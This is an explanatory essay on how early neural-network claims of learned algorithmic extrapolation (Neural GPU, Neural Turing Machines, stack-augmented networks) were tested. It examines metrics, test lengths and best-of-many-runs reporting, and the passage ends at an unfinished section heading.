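# How early claims of learned algorithmic extrapolation were evaluated, and how the tests became stricter

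## What it means to claim that a network learned an algorithm

Researchers can train a neural network to imitate a computation by giving it examples, such as pairs of numbers with their sums or lists with their sorted versions. The network is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them in small steps until the network's outputs match the examples. Between 2014 and 2018, several research groups trained networks on short examples of copying, sorting, addition or multiplication, then reported correct answers on much longer ones. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) made one of the boldest of these claims in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*. They trained a network called the Neural GPU to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits (binary digits) and found no errors on any number they tried, up to 2,000 bits.

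Such a result is interesting because of the length of the numbers. Schoolbook addition repeats one small step for each digit (add two digits and the incoming carry, write a digit, pass on the new carry), and the step doesn't depend on how many digits are left. It therefore works on numbers of any size, which Kaiser and Sutskever call an essential property of algorithms. Memorized answers don't carry over to longer numbers. There are about 1.1 trillion pairs of 20-bit numbers, and the Neural GPU trained on roughly 200,000 examples, so it can't have been recalling 20-bit answers one by one. It could still have found a shortcut that happens to work on short numbers.

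Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, raised this worry about their own network, trained to add numbers and to predict the output of short computer programs. They described two ways to get many sums right without knowing how to add. One is to add each column separately and ignore carries, and the other is to memorise all sums of two-digit numbers and split longer numbers into two-digit blocks. On random four-digit numbers, the block method gets about half of the sums entirely right, because a carry crosses from the lower block to the upper one 49.5% of the time. On random twenty-digit numbers there are nine such crossings, and the method gets about 0.2% right. They said they did not know how much their network relied on memorisation, and that the way to find out would be to test it on data very different from the training data.

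Length extrapolation means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, called generalisation well beyond the training range the "hallmark" of a network that has learned a compact internal program. It matters how far beyond that range the network can go. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, discussed a network from the 1990s that could follow a run of *a*s with an equal run of *b*s, but only over a limited range of lengths. They judged that it mostly relied on memorised patterns and had not learned to count.

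Success on long inputs does not prove that a network has learned the rule. It rules out a lookup table, but the network could still be using a procedure that is nearly always right, such as an addition method that handles short carries but fails on long ones. Failure on long inputs is good evidence that the network either has not learned the rule or lacks the capacity to apply it.

### The networks

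In 2014, the standard model for sequences was the recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries forward an internal state of fixed size. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory (LSTM) network. A long enough input contains more information than the state can hold, so most of the new designs added memory.

The Neural Turing Machine of Graves and colleagues adds an external memory to a neural network. The network, called the controller, can write to and read from chosen rows of a table of numbers. To copy a sequence, it writes each item to the next row, returns to the start and reads the rows back in order. The number of weights does not grow with the number of rows, so the same learned procedure can run with different memory sizes, but each test uses a fixed size. Their copying network had 128 rows, and on longer sequences it began to overwrite its earlier entries.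 Kant's review *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) describes a successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, which also tracks the order of its writes and which rows are in use.

Joulin and Mikolov gave their network stacks instead. A stack is a pile on which only the top item is accessible. The network can push an item on, pop one off or leave the pile alone. Training by small steps requires smooth quantities, so the network takes a weighted blend of these actions, and the small imprecisions add up on very long sequences. Joulin and Mikolov partly fixed this by rounding the blend to a single action at test time. Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, built a different kind of neural stack, along with queues (first in, first out) and double-ended queues.

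The Neural GPU places the whole input in a grid of numbers, with no separate memory, and repeatedly applies one small update to every cell at once. The update is a convolution, so a cell's new value depends only on the cell and its near neighbours. The number of repetitions equals the number of symbols in the input. Two 20-bit numbers and the sign between them make 41 symbols, so the update runs 41 times, while for two 2,000-bit numbers it runs 4,001 times. Every repetition uses the same weights, about 30,000 in total. A test at 2,000 bits therefore runs the learned update nearly a hundred times as often as training on numbers of up to 20 bits did, on a grid nearly a hundred times as long.

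That growth in both directions lets the Neural GPU do more computation on long inputs. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) compares it with recurrent networks and Neural Turing Machines, which perform a number of operations proportional to *n* on an input of length *n*, while the Neural GPU performs a number proportional to *n*². Schoolbook multiplication needs on the order of *n*² operations, and in 2016 Price and colleagues knew of no other neural model that had learned to multiply numbers much longer than those in its training.

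### Runs and scores

A run is one complete training of a network from one random seed and one setting of the hyperparameters. The seed is the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. Hyperparameters are quantities the researcher sets by hand, such as the size of the training steps. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce quite different networks. A grid search is a set of runs that covers every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. Kaiser and Sutskever's grid search had 729 runs.

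There are two common ways to score the network. Sequence accuracy is the share of test cases in which every output symbol is correct, and symbol accuracy is the share of individual output symbols (bits or digits) that are correct. The table below shows both scores for the carry-ignoring method from *Learning to Execute* on four made-up sums.

| Sum | Correct answer | Answer without carries | Correct digits | Whole answer correct? |
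|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2314 + 5263 | 7577 | 7577 | 4 of 4 | yes |
| 4127 + 3538 | 7665 | 7655 | 3 of 4 | no |
| 1604 + 2293 | 3897 | 3897 | 4 of 4 | yes |
| 3456 + 2178 | 5634 | 5524 | 2 of 4 | no |

Thirteen of the sixteen digits are correct, so symbol accuracy is 81%, but only two of the four answers are entirely correct, so sequence accuracy is 50%. The gap between the two scores widens as outputs get longer. If a network gets each bit right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets about 98% of 20-bit outputs entirely right, but only about 14% of 2,000-bit outputs. Kaiser and Sutskever scored whole outputs, which is stricter and a strength of their result.

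Other papers used different scores, which the word "accuracy" can obscure. Grefenstette and colleagues reported both "coarse" accuracy, their name for sequence accuracy, and "fine" accuracy, the average share of each output that is correct before the first mistake. When tested on swapping neighbouring symbols in sequences longer than those in training, their queue-equipped network scored 0.55 on the coarse measure and 0.98 on the fine one. Its errors seem to have been mainly in the last two symbols. Zaremba and Sutskever reported 99% accuracy for adding two nine-digit numbers, but they gave the network the correct earlier digits when it predicted each new one, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. They warned that without this practice, called teacher forcing, their figures would almost surely be lower.

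Symbol-by-symbol scoring can also be too harsh. When copying a sequence of 120 items, the Neural Turing Machine of Graves and colleagues wrote one item twice, which shifted every later item back by one place. They considered the output subjectively close to a correct copy, but its error was high.

### Three different claims

The claim in Kaiser and Sutskever's title, "Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms", can mean that at least one training run produces a model that extrapolates, that a typical run does, or that the trained network computes the right function on every input. Papers of the period often switched between these meanings. Kaiser and Sutskever conclude that their network learned an algorithm that works without errors on much longer inputs, but they also say that usually only a few runs of a grid search reach 2,000 bits.

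A researcher can show that some run extrapolates by finding one trained network that succeeds on long inputs that played no part in choosing it. The number of failed runs doesn't matter, because one success proves that suitable weights exist and that training can reach them. This is enough to answer whether an architecture can multiply at all.

Someone who wants to use the method needs to know how a typical run performs, because they will probably train the network only once or a few times. Showing this requires fixing the hyperparameters, choosing the number of seeds beforehand, and reporting every run. Price and colleagues did roughly this when they trained each version of the Neural GPU with about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks and reported the success rate, the fraction of runs that got more than 99% of the longer test cases entirely right. *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*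 (2018) also shows typical performance by giving the minimum, median and maximum accuracy of 10 trained networks for each condition.

Researchers can sometimes find and remove the cause of the gap between a network's best run and its typical one. In early experiments, Grefenstette and colleagues found that whether their stack network learned depended on the seed, and at first they restarted training until a run worked. They then traced the failures to networks that initially tended to pop items as soon as they had pushed them, so the stack never held anything long enough to be useful. After they set the initial weights to discourage popping, training succeeded with every seed they tried on short copying sequences. The architecture was the same, but their result now came closer to describing typical runs.

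No number of successful tests can establish that a network is correct on every input. There are 2^4000 pairs of 2,000-bit numbers, which is a number with more than 1,200 digits. If a network passes 1,000 random tests without an error, its true error rate on such inputs could still be as high as about 0.3% (the usual 95% bound), and even a far lower rate would leave an astronomical number of failing inputs. The bound also applies only to the lengths and the kind of inputs tested. Kant gives an example in which Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81), then asks him for the value at 10, and later at 24. Bob answers correctly both times. However many values she asks for, she cannot be certain that he is squaring the numbers and not doing something else that has given the same answers so far. If Bob writes down x², she no longer needs to test him.

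Kant calls it program synthesis when a network writes out a program and program induction when it answers questions directly. All the networks above do program induction. To support a claim about every input, a researcher has to recover the procedure from the weights, prove something about the weights, or build the network so that its correctness does not depend on training. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) attempts the last of these with modules specified analytically for exact execution. Refuting such a claim is much easier, since one wrong answer is enough. Price and colleagues defined the "true" algorithm as one that is right on all conceivable inputs, and they found wrong answers from networks that had passed more than 99% of random long tests.

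The claim that a network learned an algorithm should cover every input that fits in the network's memory, rather than every possible input. A Neural Turing Machine with 128 rows of memory cannot copy 500 random items, but this doesn't show that it learned the wrong rule for copying, just as a pocket calculator's inability to display a 500-digit sum doesn't show that it has the wrong rule for adding.

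Three choices in the evaluation largely determine which of these claims a published result can support. Best-of-N reporting means training N networks and publishing only the best result, which shows what some run can do but not how a typical run performs. Test inputs drawn uniformly at random from all inputs of a given length almost never include the rare cases on which a nearly correct procedure fails. Choosing the test lengths freely allows researchers to stop before the length at which accuracy begins to fall, whether or not they know what that length is.

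## What the papers of 2014 to 2018 trained on, tested on and reported

Researchers made these three choices in different ways, and some did not test on longer inputs. *Grid Long Short-Term Memory* (Kalchbrenner, Danihelka and Graves, 2015) linked LSTM cells between layers as well as between time steps, and trained the resulting network to add two 15-digit numbers. The table below compares this experiment with one from each of five papers already discussed. The ratio is the longest test length divided by the longest training length. "Not stated" means that the paper does not give the information. Three of the six groups released their code, which may fill some of the gaps.

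| Paper | Task | Training range | Longest test | Ratio | Number of runs | Choice of reported run | Source of test inputs | Test cases | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graves and colleagues | copying 8-bit items | 1–20 items | 120 items | 6 | not stated | not stated | random bits | 5 sequences, plotted | loss, and plots judged by eye |
| Zaremba and Sutskever, *Learning to Execute* | adding two decimal numbers | up to 9 digits | 9 digits | 1 | not stated | not stated | uniform random numbers | not stated | symbol accuracy, with teacher forcing |
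| Joulin and Mikolov | adding two binary numbers | under 20 bits for both together | 60 bits for both together | about 3 | not stated ("multiple") | average over runs, with random restarts | not stated (leading bit always 1) | not stated | sequence accuracy |
| Grefenstette and colleagues | copying, reversing and swapping symbols | 8–64 symbols | 128 symbols | 2 | not stated (at least 10 per architecture) | best score on training data | uniform random symbols | 1,000 | sequence accuracy, and share correct before the first error |
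| Kalchbrenner and colleagues | adding two decimal numbers | 15 digits | 15 digits | 1 | not stated (1 to 50 layers tried) | best of each network type | random numbers | 100 | symbol accuracy |
| Kaiser and Sutskever | adding and multiplying binary numbers | up to 20 bits | 2,000 bits | 100 | 729 | best of the grid search | not stated | not stated | sequence accuracy |

All six groups gave the lengths and the metric, so a reader can check how far each network went. In the last five columns, which cover how the groups ran and scored the test, 12 of the 30 cells read "not stated". Five of those 12 are for the number of runs, so in most cases a reader can't check how many attempts the result took. Only Kaiser and Sutskever gave a total. Grefenstette and colleagues listed five learning rates and two network sizes, which makes ten settings for each kind of memory, but did not say how many seeds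 they used for each setting. Three groups did not give the number of test cases, two did not explain how they generated them, and two did not explain how they picked the run.

### How much longer the test inputs were

Four of the six experiments used test inputs longer than any in training. Zaremba and Sutskever drew their training and test problems from the same distribution and left other tests to later work. Kalchbrenner and colleagues fixed the length at 15 digits in both training and testing. They wanted to show that the extra connections help a network learn a hard task from fewer examples, and testing at the training length is the right way to do that.

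Some later mentions of the Grid LSTM result overstate it. Kaiser and Sutskever described the Grid LSTM as able to learn to multiply 15-digit numbers, although its arithmetic task was addition. *Wider and Deeper, Cheaper and Faster*, a 2017 paper on another LSTM design, reused the addition task and a second task, memorising 20 symbols. It compared designs by how many training examples they needed. On addition, the new design needed 298,000 and the Grid LSTM 550,000; on memorisation, they needed 54,000 and 150,000. These figures measure how fast a network learns at one length, not how well it handles longer sums.

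Graves and colleagues did not evaluate their five tasks in the same way. Besides copying, they tested associative recall on longer inputs. In that task, the network reads a list of items, is shown one of them again, and must produce the next item in the list. The training lists had 2 to 6 items of 18 bits each, and the test lists had up to 15. They plotted the average loss against the number of items, which shows where performance starts to decline. The better of their two networks was nearly perfect up to 12 items, and at 15 items its loss was still below one bit per list. Blind guessing would give a loss of 18 bits, and a loss of one bit corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of one half.

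"Neural Turing Machines" does not report tests on sequences longer than those in training for the remaining two tasks, predicting bits from a random source and sorting. The sorting network always received 20 items and returned the 16 with the highest priority. The abstract lists sorting, copying and recall as algorithms the network can infer, but the paper shows extrapolation only for copying, repeated copying and recall.

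In Graves and colleagues' repeated copying experiment, the network was trained on sequences of up to ten items, each given with a number up to ten. It had to output the sequence that many times and then write an end marker. Graves and colleagues then tested it on sequences twice as long and, separately, on twice as many repetitions. The network copied the longer sequences almost perfectly. With more repetitions it kept copying fairly accurately but did not keep track of how many it had made, and it wrote an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. They suspected that this happened because they had entered the number of repetitions as a single rescaled value, which does not easily generalise beyond a fixed range. They would have missed this failure if they had varied only the length.

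Better training may be enough to fix the Neural Turing Machine's extrapolation errors. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, tried to improve the architecture's predictions and reported highly accurate output for repeated copying at twice the training length and twice the number of repetitions. For plain copying, he reported highly accurate output at six times the training length, the same ratio as in the original paper.

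The ratios in the table do not all use the same unit. Joulin and Mikolov counted the bits of both numbers together, so their longest test could be the sum of two 30-bit numbers. Kaiser and Sutskever counted the bits of each number separately.

Percentages are also harder to interpret when a test mixes familiar and unfamiliar lengths. Besides addition, Joulin and Mikolov trained networks on counting patterns, such as a run of *a*s followed by equally long runs of *b*s, *c*s and *d*s. They trained on runs shorter than 20, tested on runs of up to 60, and reported the percentage of all the tested lengths that the network got right. They pointed out that a network that handled only the training lengths would score about 33%. Their LSTM scored 68.3% on the four-letter pattern, or 41 of the 60 lengths. If it got all the training lengths right, it succeeded on only about half of the longer ones.

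How hard a test is depends on the task as well as on the ratio of test length to training length. Grefenstette and colleagues only doubled the length, but that was enough to separate their networks on copying. A four-layer LSTM copied 98% of sequences correctly within the training range and 1% of the longer ones, while the network with a queue correctly copied every sequence in both ranges. Grefenstette and colleagues also built two tasks modelled on translation, one that requires moving verbs to a later position and one that requires picking articles that match the gender of each noun. On these, an ordinary eight-layer LSTM got 98% to 99% of both the shorter and the longer sequences right. They attributed this to the short, local dependencies that dominate the two tasks, which a network can handle without keeping track of anything over a long distance.

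### Which run the reader sees

Two of the six groups reported the run that did best on the task itself. Kaiser and Sutskever did this for results on numbers far longer than those in training, and Kalchbrenner and colleagues did it at the training length. Reporting the best run is easier to defend when the paper also shows the other runs. For the memorisation task, Kalchbrenner and colleagues plotted the depth of each network that reached a given accuracy and the number of examples it needed, and they noted fairly high variance among the networks that solved the task. The plot omits networks that never reached that accuracy, so it does not show how often training failed.

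Grefenstette and colleagues used a stricter rule, keeping the network of each architecture that had the lowest average perplexity on the training data. Perplexity is lower when a network gives more probability to the correct symbols. They admitted that in most cases this rule did not pick the most accurate network. Because the rule used no information from the longer sequences, it did not inflate the scores on them, and anyone could apply it without long test cases.

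They also pointed out that the LSTMs they compared against performed similarly whatever their random starting weights, so the selection mainly helped their own networks. When researchers compare two architectures by their best runs, the one whose results vary more from run to run gains more from the selection, even if both have the same average.

Joulin and Mikolov averaged their addition results over several runs and drew error bars. They said the bars were larger than in their other experiments because some runs overfitted the training data. Each run included random restarts, meaning they trained from several starting points, so the average describes the whole procedure of restarting and selecting. A single training run would probably do worse. They did not say how many restarts they used or how they chose among them.

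The ordinary LSTM failed on some lengths of two of the five counting patterns, but Joulin and Mikolov wrote that it should reach 100% on all of them with a finer hyperparameter search. Differences in such a table can reflect how much effort went into tuning each network as well as what each architecture can learn. Joulin and Mikolov's own network scored 43.3% on one pattern, and 100% after they rounded its stack operations at test time.

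*Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) trained a network that moves left or right along a memory tape in discrete steps, whereas the original Neural Turing Machine spreads its attention over many positions. Gradient descent does not work directly on discrete moves, so they used reinforcement learning, which makes a sequence of actions more likely if it led to a good result. The network learned to reverse a sequence and to copy one several times. Zaremba and Sutskever wrote that its success depended heavily on the design of the controller, that the model was very difficult to train, and that it could solve only relatively simple problems.

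*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) reported that its model either converged within 20,000 updates or got stuck and never converged. When results split this way, the fraction of runs that succeed, together with the accuracy of those runs, is a much better summary than the average over all runs. If half the runs reach 100% and the other half reach 10%, the average is 55%, and no run performs anywhere near that.

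By 2018 some researchers reported the spread of their results. *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, for example, gives the minimum, median and maximum, so a reader can tell whether a good result is typical or lucky.

### The test inputs and the scores

All four groups that said how they generated their test inputs for copying or arithmetic drew them at random. None of the six described a test with inputs chosen for any property other than size, such as a long carry chain in a sum. Random bits test copying about as well as any others, because a copying procedure treats every bit the same way. But some addition problems require the network to pass information across many more positions than a typical random one does, and a random test may include none of them.

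Four of Joulin and Mikolov's five counting patterns have exactly one string for each run length, so testing every length up to 60 covers every case in that range.

Random inputs can also make a task easier if some answers are more common than others. Zaremba and Sutskever checked for this in *Learning to Execute* by counting the characters in the correct outputs of 10,000 random programs. There are 12 possible output characters, so blind guessing would be right about 8.3% of the time. The digit 1 was the most common first character, at 20.3%. They concluded that a network exploiting such patterns would still fall far short of the accuracy they measured.

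Among the groups that reported it, the number of test cases ranged from a handful to 1,000. Graves and colleagues showed one copied sequence at each of five lengths. These examples show that the network can copy far beyond its training range, but they are too few to give an error rate, especially at 120 items, where the network duplicated an item in the only sequence shown. Grefenstette and colleagues used 1,000 sequences and reported the share their models got right both within and beyond the training range, so the two results can be compared directly.

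Kalchbrenner and colleagues tested networks on 100 unseen sums and stopped training when a network got all of them right. This rule can make a network look more accurate than it is. A network that gets 98% of sums entirely right would pass a single check on 100 random sums about 13% of the time, but over ten checks with fresh sums, it would pass at least once about 76% of the time. The effect was probably small in their experiment, because every training example was also new to the network, and they reported that training and test accuracy agreed closely.

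The choice of metric affected the figures more. Joulin and Mikolov, Grefenstette and colleagues, and Kaiser and Sutskever used sequence accuracy. Kalchbrenner and colleagues used symbol accuracy. So did Zaremba and Sutskever, whose figure for blind guessing is the chance of getting one character right. If errors were independent, 99% accuracy per digit on nine-digit sums would mean that about 90% of answers were entirely correct.

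The difference between per-digit accuracy and the share of sums entirely right is larger for weaker networks. Kalchbrenner and colleagues listed 67% per-digit accuracy for the best network in which each layer had its own weights. If errors were independent, that network would get only about 0.2% of 15-digit sums entirely right, so a reader who took 67% as the share of correct sums would be badly misled. Their best network, which reused the same weights in all 18 layers, scored above 99%, so it was clearly the better of the two.

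Kalchbrenner and colleagues were stricter in another respect. They gave the network no earlier output digits, neither the correct ones (teacher forcing) nor its own, so it had to keep track of what it had already written.

### What readers had noticed by 2018

At first, reviewers mostly repeated the summaries given in the papers themselves. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes the Neural Turing Machine's solutions as generalising "reasonably well" to longer inputs. This is a fair description of its copying and recall, but not of its failure to count repetitions.

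Kant was more sceptical in his 2018 survey. He wrote that many models, including the Neural GPU, the Neural RAM and the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, need many random restarts to find suitable starting weights. The Neural RAM's controller chooses among 14 predefined operations, while the Neural Programmer-Interpreter calls smaller programs and learns from complete records of the steps a program takes. He also noted that the Neural GPU's performance varied greatly with its starting weights.

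Kant discussed the restarts as a difficulty in training. He thought that more flexible models could in theory do more but were harder to train, and that the need for restarts was part of that difficulty. He did not discuss what the restarts meant for the published scores. If a model needs many restarts and a paper reports one good result, readers need to know how many starts came before it. Five of the six papers in the table do not give that number.

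Kant's survey also shows how hard it was to compare the models. The Neural RAM copied, merged, permuted and reversed lists of up to about 50 elements. Kant thought this impressive because the solutions took hundreds of steps, but he pointed out that the model had not been tested on sorting, which would have allowed a comparison with the Neural Turing Machine. He found the Differentiable Neural Computer, the successor to the Neural Turing Machine, more capable on some tasks, including finding shortest paths in graphs, though the graphs were not very large. Hierarchical Attentive Memory arranges its memory as a binary tree, so the number of steps needed to find an item grows only with the logarithm of the memory's size. Kant reported that a controller did far better on programming tasks with this memory than without it.

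Kant's description of Pointer Networks is the most useful for judging claims about longer inputs. A Pointer Network builds its answer by choosing items from its input. Its designers applied it to geometric problems, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour that visits each point in a set once. The network could handle problems somewhat larger than those it was trained on. Kant wrote that its answers to still larger problems were poor and sometimes not valid tours, because they visited some points twice and left others out. An average tour length would not show this unless the researchers also checked that every answer was a valid tour.

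Kant proposed two ways to gain confidence in a model that gives answers but not a program: testing it on much larger inputs, and testing it on inputs that are tricky for some other reason. The papers in the table used the first method or neither. Kant asked whether the Neural GPU might still fail on corner cases in thousand-digit additions, and cited the failures that Price and colleagues had found in 2016. He put more trust in recursive versions of the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, because they could be proved to generalise.

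## Reporting the best of many training runs

Kaiser and Sutskever gave the size of their grid search, so readers can work out how best-of-N reporting affected the Neural GPU's results. The search covered every combination of three values for each of six hyperparameters, which made 729 networks (3^6 = 729), each with its own random seed. Four of the hyperparameters were the learning rate (the size of the training steps), the scale of the initial weights, the amount of noise added to each step, and the rate of dropout, which sets a small share of the network's values to zero at random. The other two set how accurate a network had to be before it moved on to longer numbers, and how quickly training merged six separate copies of the weights into one.

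Almost all of the 729 networks fit the training data. Many of them usually handled 40-bit or even 200-bit numbers, but only a few handled 2,000-bit numbers without an error. The published results show 100% accuracy for the Neural GPU at every length, for both addition and multiplication, because they come from the best networks in the grid.

Each setting got only one run, so the grid doesn't show whether a network succeeded because of its settings or its seed. A reader who copied a successful network's settings would reproduce the result most of the time if the settings were responsible, but might need hundreds of attempts if the seed was. Training the winning setting again with 20 new seeds would have settled this, but Kaiser and Sutskever report no such test.

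In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) trained the original Neural GPU on multiplication five times, using the size and dropout rate from the original paper and the released code's defaults for everything else. Only some of the runs got at least 90% of the output bits right on 200-bit numbers. However, the defaults may not match the settings in Kaiser and Sutskever's grid search. Price and colleagues found that the released code had gradient noise switched off, although Kaiser and Sutskever had described it as important.

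### Choosing the winner

Kaiser and Sutskever do not state which data they used to pick the networks they reported. They could hardly have picked them by accuracy on numbers of up to 20 bits, because nearly all of the networks fit those. They must have looked at longer numbers at some point, either the 2,000-bit tests themselves or an intermediate length such as 200 bits.

The instructions in Kaiser and Price's *neural-gpu*, published with a later version of the code, show how to start a single run with a single seed and how to plot groups of runs, but they give no rule for choosing among runs. The commands for the experiments on decimal carries set an option called "forward_max" to 201, the number of symbols in a sum of two 100-digit numbers. This suggests that the program scored networks on long inputs during training.

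Kaiser and Sutskever's 100% score is a fair measure of the winning network if they picked it on one set of long inputs and tested it on another. If they used the same inputs for both, part of the score could be luck. A network that gets 99% of long products entirely right has about a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 random tests. With five such networks, the chance that at least one makes no errors is about 90%. Picking that one would inflate the score by only one percentage point, but a network that does make errors would be reported as making none.

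Kaiser and Sutskever also trained the comparison networks many times. They trained Joulin and Mikolov's stack network on binary addition 729 times and reported the best result, which was 100% at 25 bits, 88% at 100 bits and 0% at 200 bits. They were right to do this, because the best of 729 runs tends to beat the best of ten even when two architectures are equally good. The tuning was less equal, because the stack network's runs all used the settings in its released code and differed only in their seeds, while the Neural GPU's runs covered 729 combinations of settings.

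### How the number of runs changes the result

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then all N runs fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.5%, a grid of 729 runs contains three or four successes on average, which fits Kaiser and Sutskever's description, and has a 97% chance of containing at least one. A group that trains 15 networks under the same conditions has a 7% chance of at least one success. The first group will almost certainly publish a network that multiplies 2,000-bit numbers, while the second will probably conclude that the architecture can't do it, even though the groups differ only in their computing budgets. A group would need about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

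The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success, but in a grid search some settings are better than others. For a given average chance of success, a grid with unequal chances is at least as likely to contain a success as the formula implies, so 97% is a lower bound.

Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues, including Kaiser and Sutskever, measured how often training runs succeeded on multiplication at a shorter length. In *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015), they trained Neural GPUs on 20-digit binary numbers, tested them on 200-digit ones, and counted how many runs fell below each of four error thresholds.

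| Condition | Error under 1% | Under 2% | Under 3% | Under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gradient noise | 28 | 90 | 172 | 387 |
| With gradient noise | 58 | 159 | 282 | 570 |

They report 7,290 runs, ten times the size of the original grid, but don't make clear whether that is the total or the number for each condition. If it is the number for each condition, the success rates at the 1% threshold are 0.4% without noise and 0.8% with it. If it is the total and the runs were split evenly, the rates are 0.8% and 1.6%. At these rates, a group with 15 runs would have had between a 6% and a 21% chance of finding at least one good network, and a group with 729 runs would have had at least a 94% chance.

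These rates are for numbers ten times the training length, a much easier target than 2,000 bits. Kaiser and Sutskever wrote that a significant fraction of their networks worked well at 200 bits, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of about 1%. They may have counted networks with more than 1% error as working well. Among runs trained without gradient noise, nearly 14 times as many passed at the 5% error threshold as at the 1% threshold, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

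The number of runs also limits what a negative result shows. If none of 729 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% (the 95% bound), and a larger search might find a network that works. Kaiser and Sutskever failed to train a network to multiply long decimal numbers, but a year later Price and colleagues reported that direct training on examples sometimes worked. They made success much more common with larger networks and staged training, in which the network learned multiplication in base 2, then base 4, then base 10. All three network sizes they tried learned the task with those stages, but the smallest struggled when the middle stage used base 5.

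### How far the best of 1,121 runs got

Price and colleagues trained the same decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds. For each trained network, they found the carry chain length at which it got half the sums wrong. A carry chain's length is the number of consecutive digit positions through which a single carry travels. The training sums had 20 digits, so no chain in training could be longer than 20.

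The networks fell into two groups, with almost none in between. In 94% of the runs, accuracy dropped below half at chains of 7 to 9 digits. Another 5.5%, or about 62 runs, reached at least 33 digits. About 1% reached at least 52, and the best run reached 112.

The table below applies the best-of-N formula to Price and colleagues' fractions to estimate what groups with different budgets would have reported for this network. The last column gives the result that the best run would exceed half the time, using a power law to fill in values between the published points. Under a power law, multiplying the chain length by a fixed factor always divides the share of runs that reach it by the same amount.

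| Number of runs | Chance that the best run reaches 33 digits | Chance that it reaches 52 digits | Median best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 1% | 7–9 digits |
| 5 | 25% | 5% | 7–9 digits |
| 15 | 57% | 14% | about 34 digits |
| 100 | 99.7% | 63% | about 58 digits |
| 729 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | about 110 digits |

A paper based on five runs would probably have reported that the network handles carries of about eight digits, and one based on 729 runs would have reported about 110. Someone who trains the network once should expect about eight. A best result therefore needs to come with the number of runs. The median best result for several numbers of runs is more useful, because readers can look up the number they can do themselves.

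Price and colleagues noted that the successful runs seemed to follow roughly a power law. From it they estimated that finding a network that carries through 1,000 digits would take 200 million trials, and concluded that this is not a promising way to find networks that generalise far. A power law through the three points they quote (33, 52 and 112 digits) gives between one and seven million trials, depending on which points set the slope. They may have fitted the curve to all the successful runs, which could make it steeper. Both estimates are rough because they depend on about 60 runs, and the far end of the curve depends on a single run. Their conclusion holds either way, since a million trainings is also too many.

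### Success rates and how uncertain they are

As a group trains more networks, the best result keeps improving, while the estimated success rate settles around its true value. Price and colleagues adopted the success rate because results varied so much from seed to seed that they couldn't otherwise tell whether a change to the network had helped. For the same reason, they used about 15 seeds on each of their 13 tasks.

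They did this for Neural GPUs with 24, 128 and 256 filters. The number of filters determines how much information each cell of the grid can hold. On the training data, 70%, 99% and 100% of the runs, respectively, passed the 99% accuracy threshold, compared with 41%, 53% and 53% on the longer test data. So at the largest size, nearly half the runs learned the training task but failed to extrapolate.

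The success rate also showed that some changes improved results on the training data but worsened them on longer test data. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, raised the share of 24-filter runs that passed on the training data from 70% to 85%, but lowered the share that passed on the longer data from 41% to 26%. At 128 filters, every run with batch normalisation passed on the training data, but only 24% passed on the longer data.

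Price and colleagues call their success rate a reliable estimate of the quality of a network's settings. Fifteen runs may be enough for some uses of the rate, but on one task they can't distinguish a network that succeeds 40% of the time from one that succeeds 53% of the time. If 8 of 15 runs succeed (53%), the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 27% to 79%. If 6 succeed (40%), it runs from 16% to 68%. If none succeed, the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

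Price and colleagues' published percentages are more precise than this because each one pools 13 tasks and therefore about 195 runs. Each is uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction, so the improvement from 41% to 53% is probably real. Most of the changes they tested moved the rate by no more than ten points, and they wrote that nobody would detect an effect that small without an experiment of this size. Gradient noise, for example, moved their rate from 41% to 43% for the small network and left it at 53% for the medium one, while Neelakantan and colleagues found that it doubled the number of successful runs on multiplication.

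A success rate averaged over 13 tasks doesn't show the chance of success on any one of them. A rate of 53% could mean that about half of the runs succeed on each task, or that all runs succeed on seven tasks and none succeed on the other six. The tasks probably differ a great deal, since Kaiser and Sutskever found that every copying network converged quickly and generalised perfectly, while multiplication at 2,000 bits succeeded only a few times in 729.

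Two methods can have the same best result and very different success rates. Neelakantan and colleagues tested gradient noise on the Neural RAM, which had to find an item in a linked list, a list whose items sit at scattered memory positions and each point to the next. They took the three best settings from a large grid search and trained each with the same 100 seeds, with and without noise. Without noise, 1, 0 and 3 of the 100 runs reached perfect accuracy. With noise, 5, 22 and 7 did. Under best-of-100 reporting, two of the three settings would show 100% accuracy both with and without noise, and the benefit would disappear. Over all three settings, the count rose from 4 successes in 300 runs to 34. (They describe this as more than a tenfold gain, though their own counts give 8.5.)

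They also reported both the best and the average results in an experiment on recognising handwritten digits with a very deep network. In one setup with gradient noise, the best of 40 runs got 94.5% of the test images right and the average run got 49.7%. Together, the two figures show that the outcome of training this network varies widely from run to run.

### When reporting the best run is defensible

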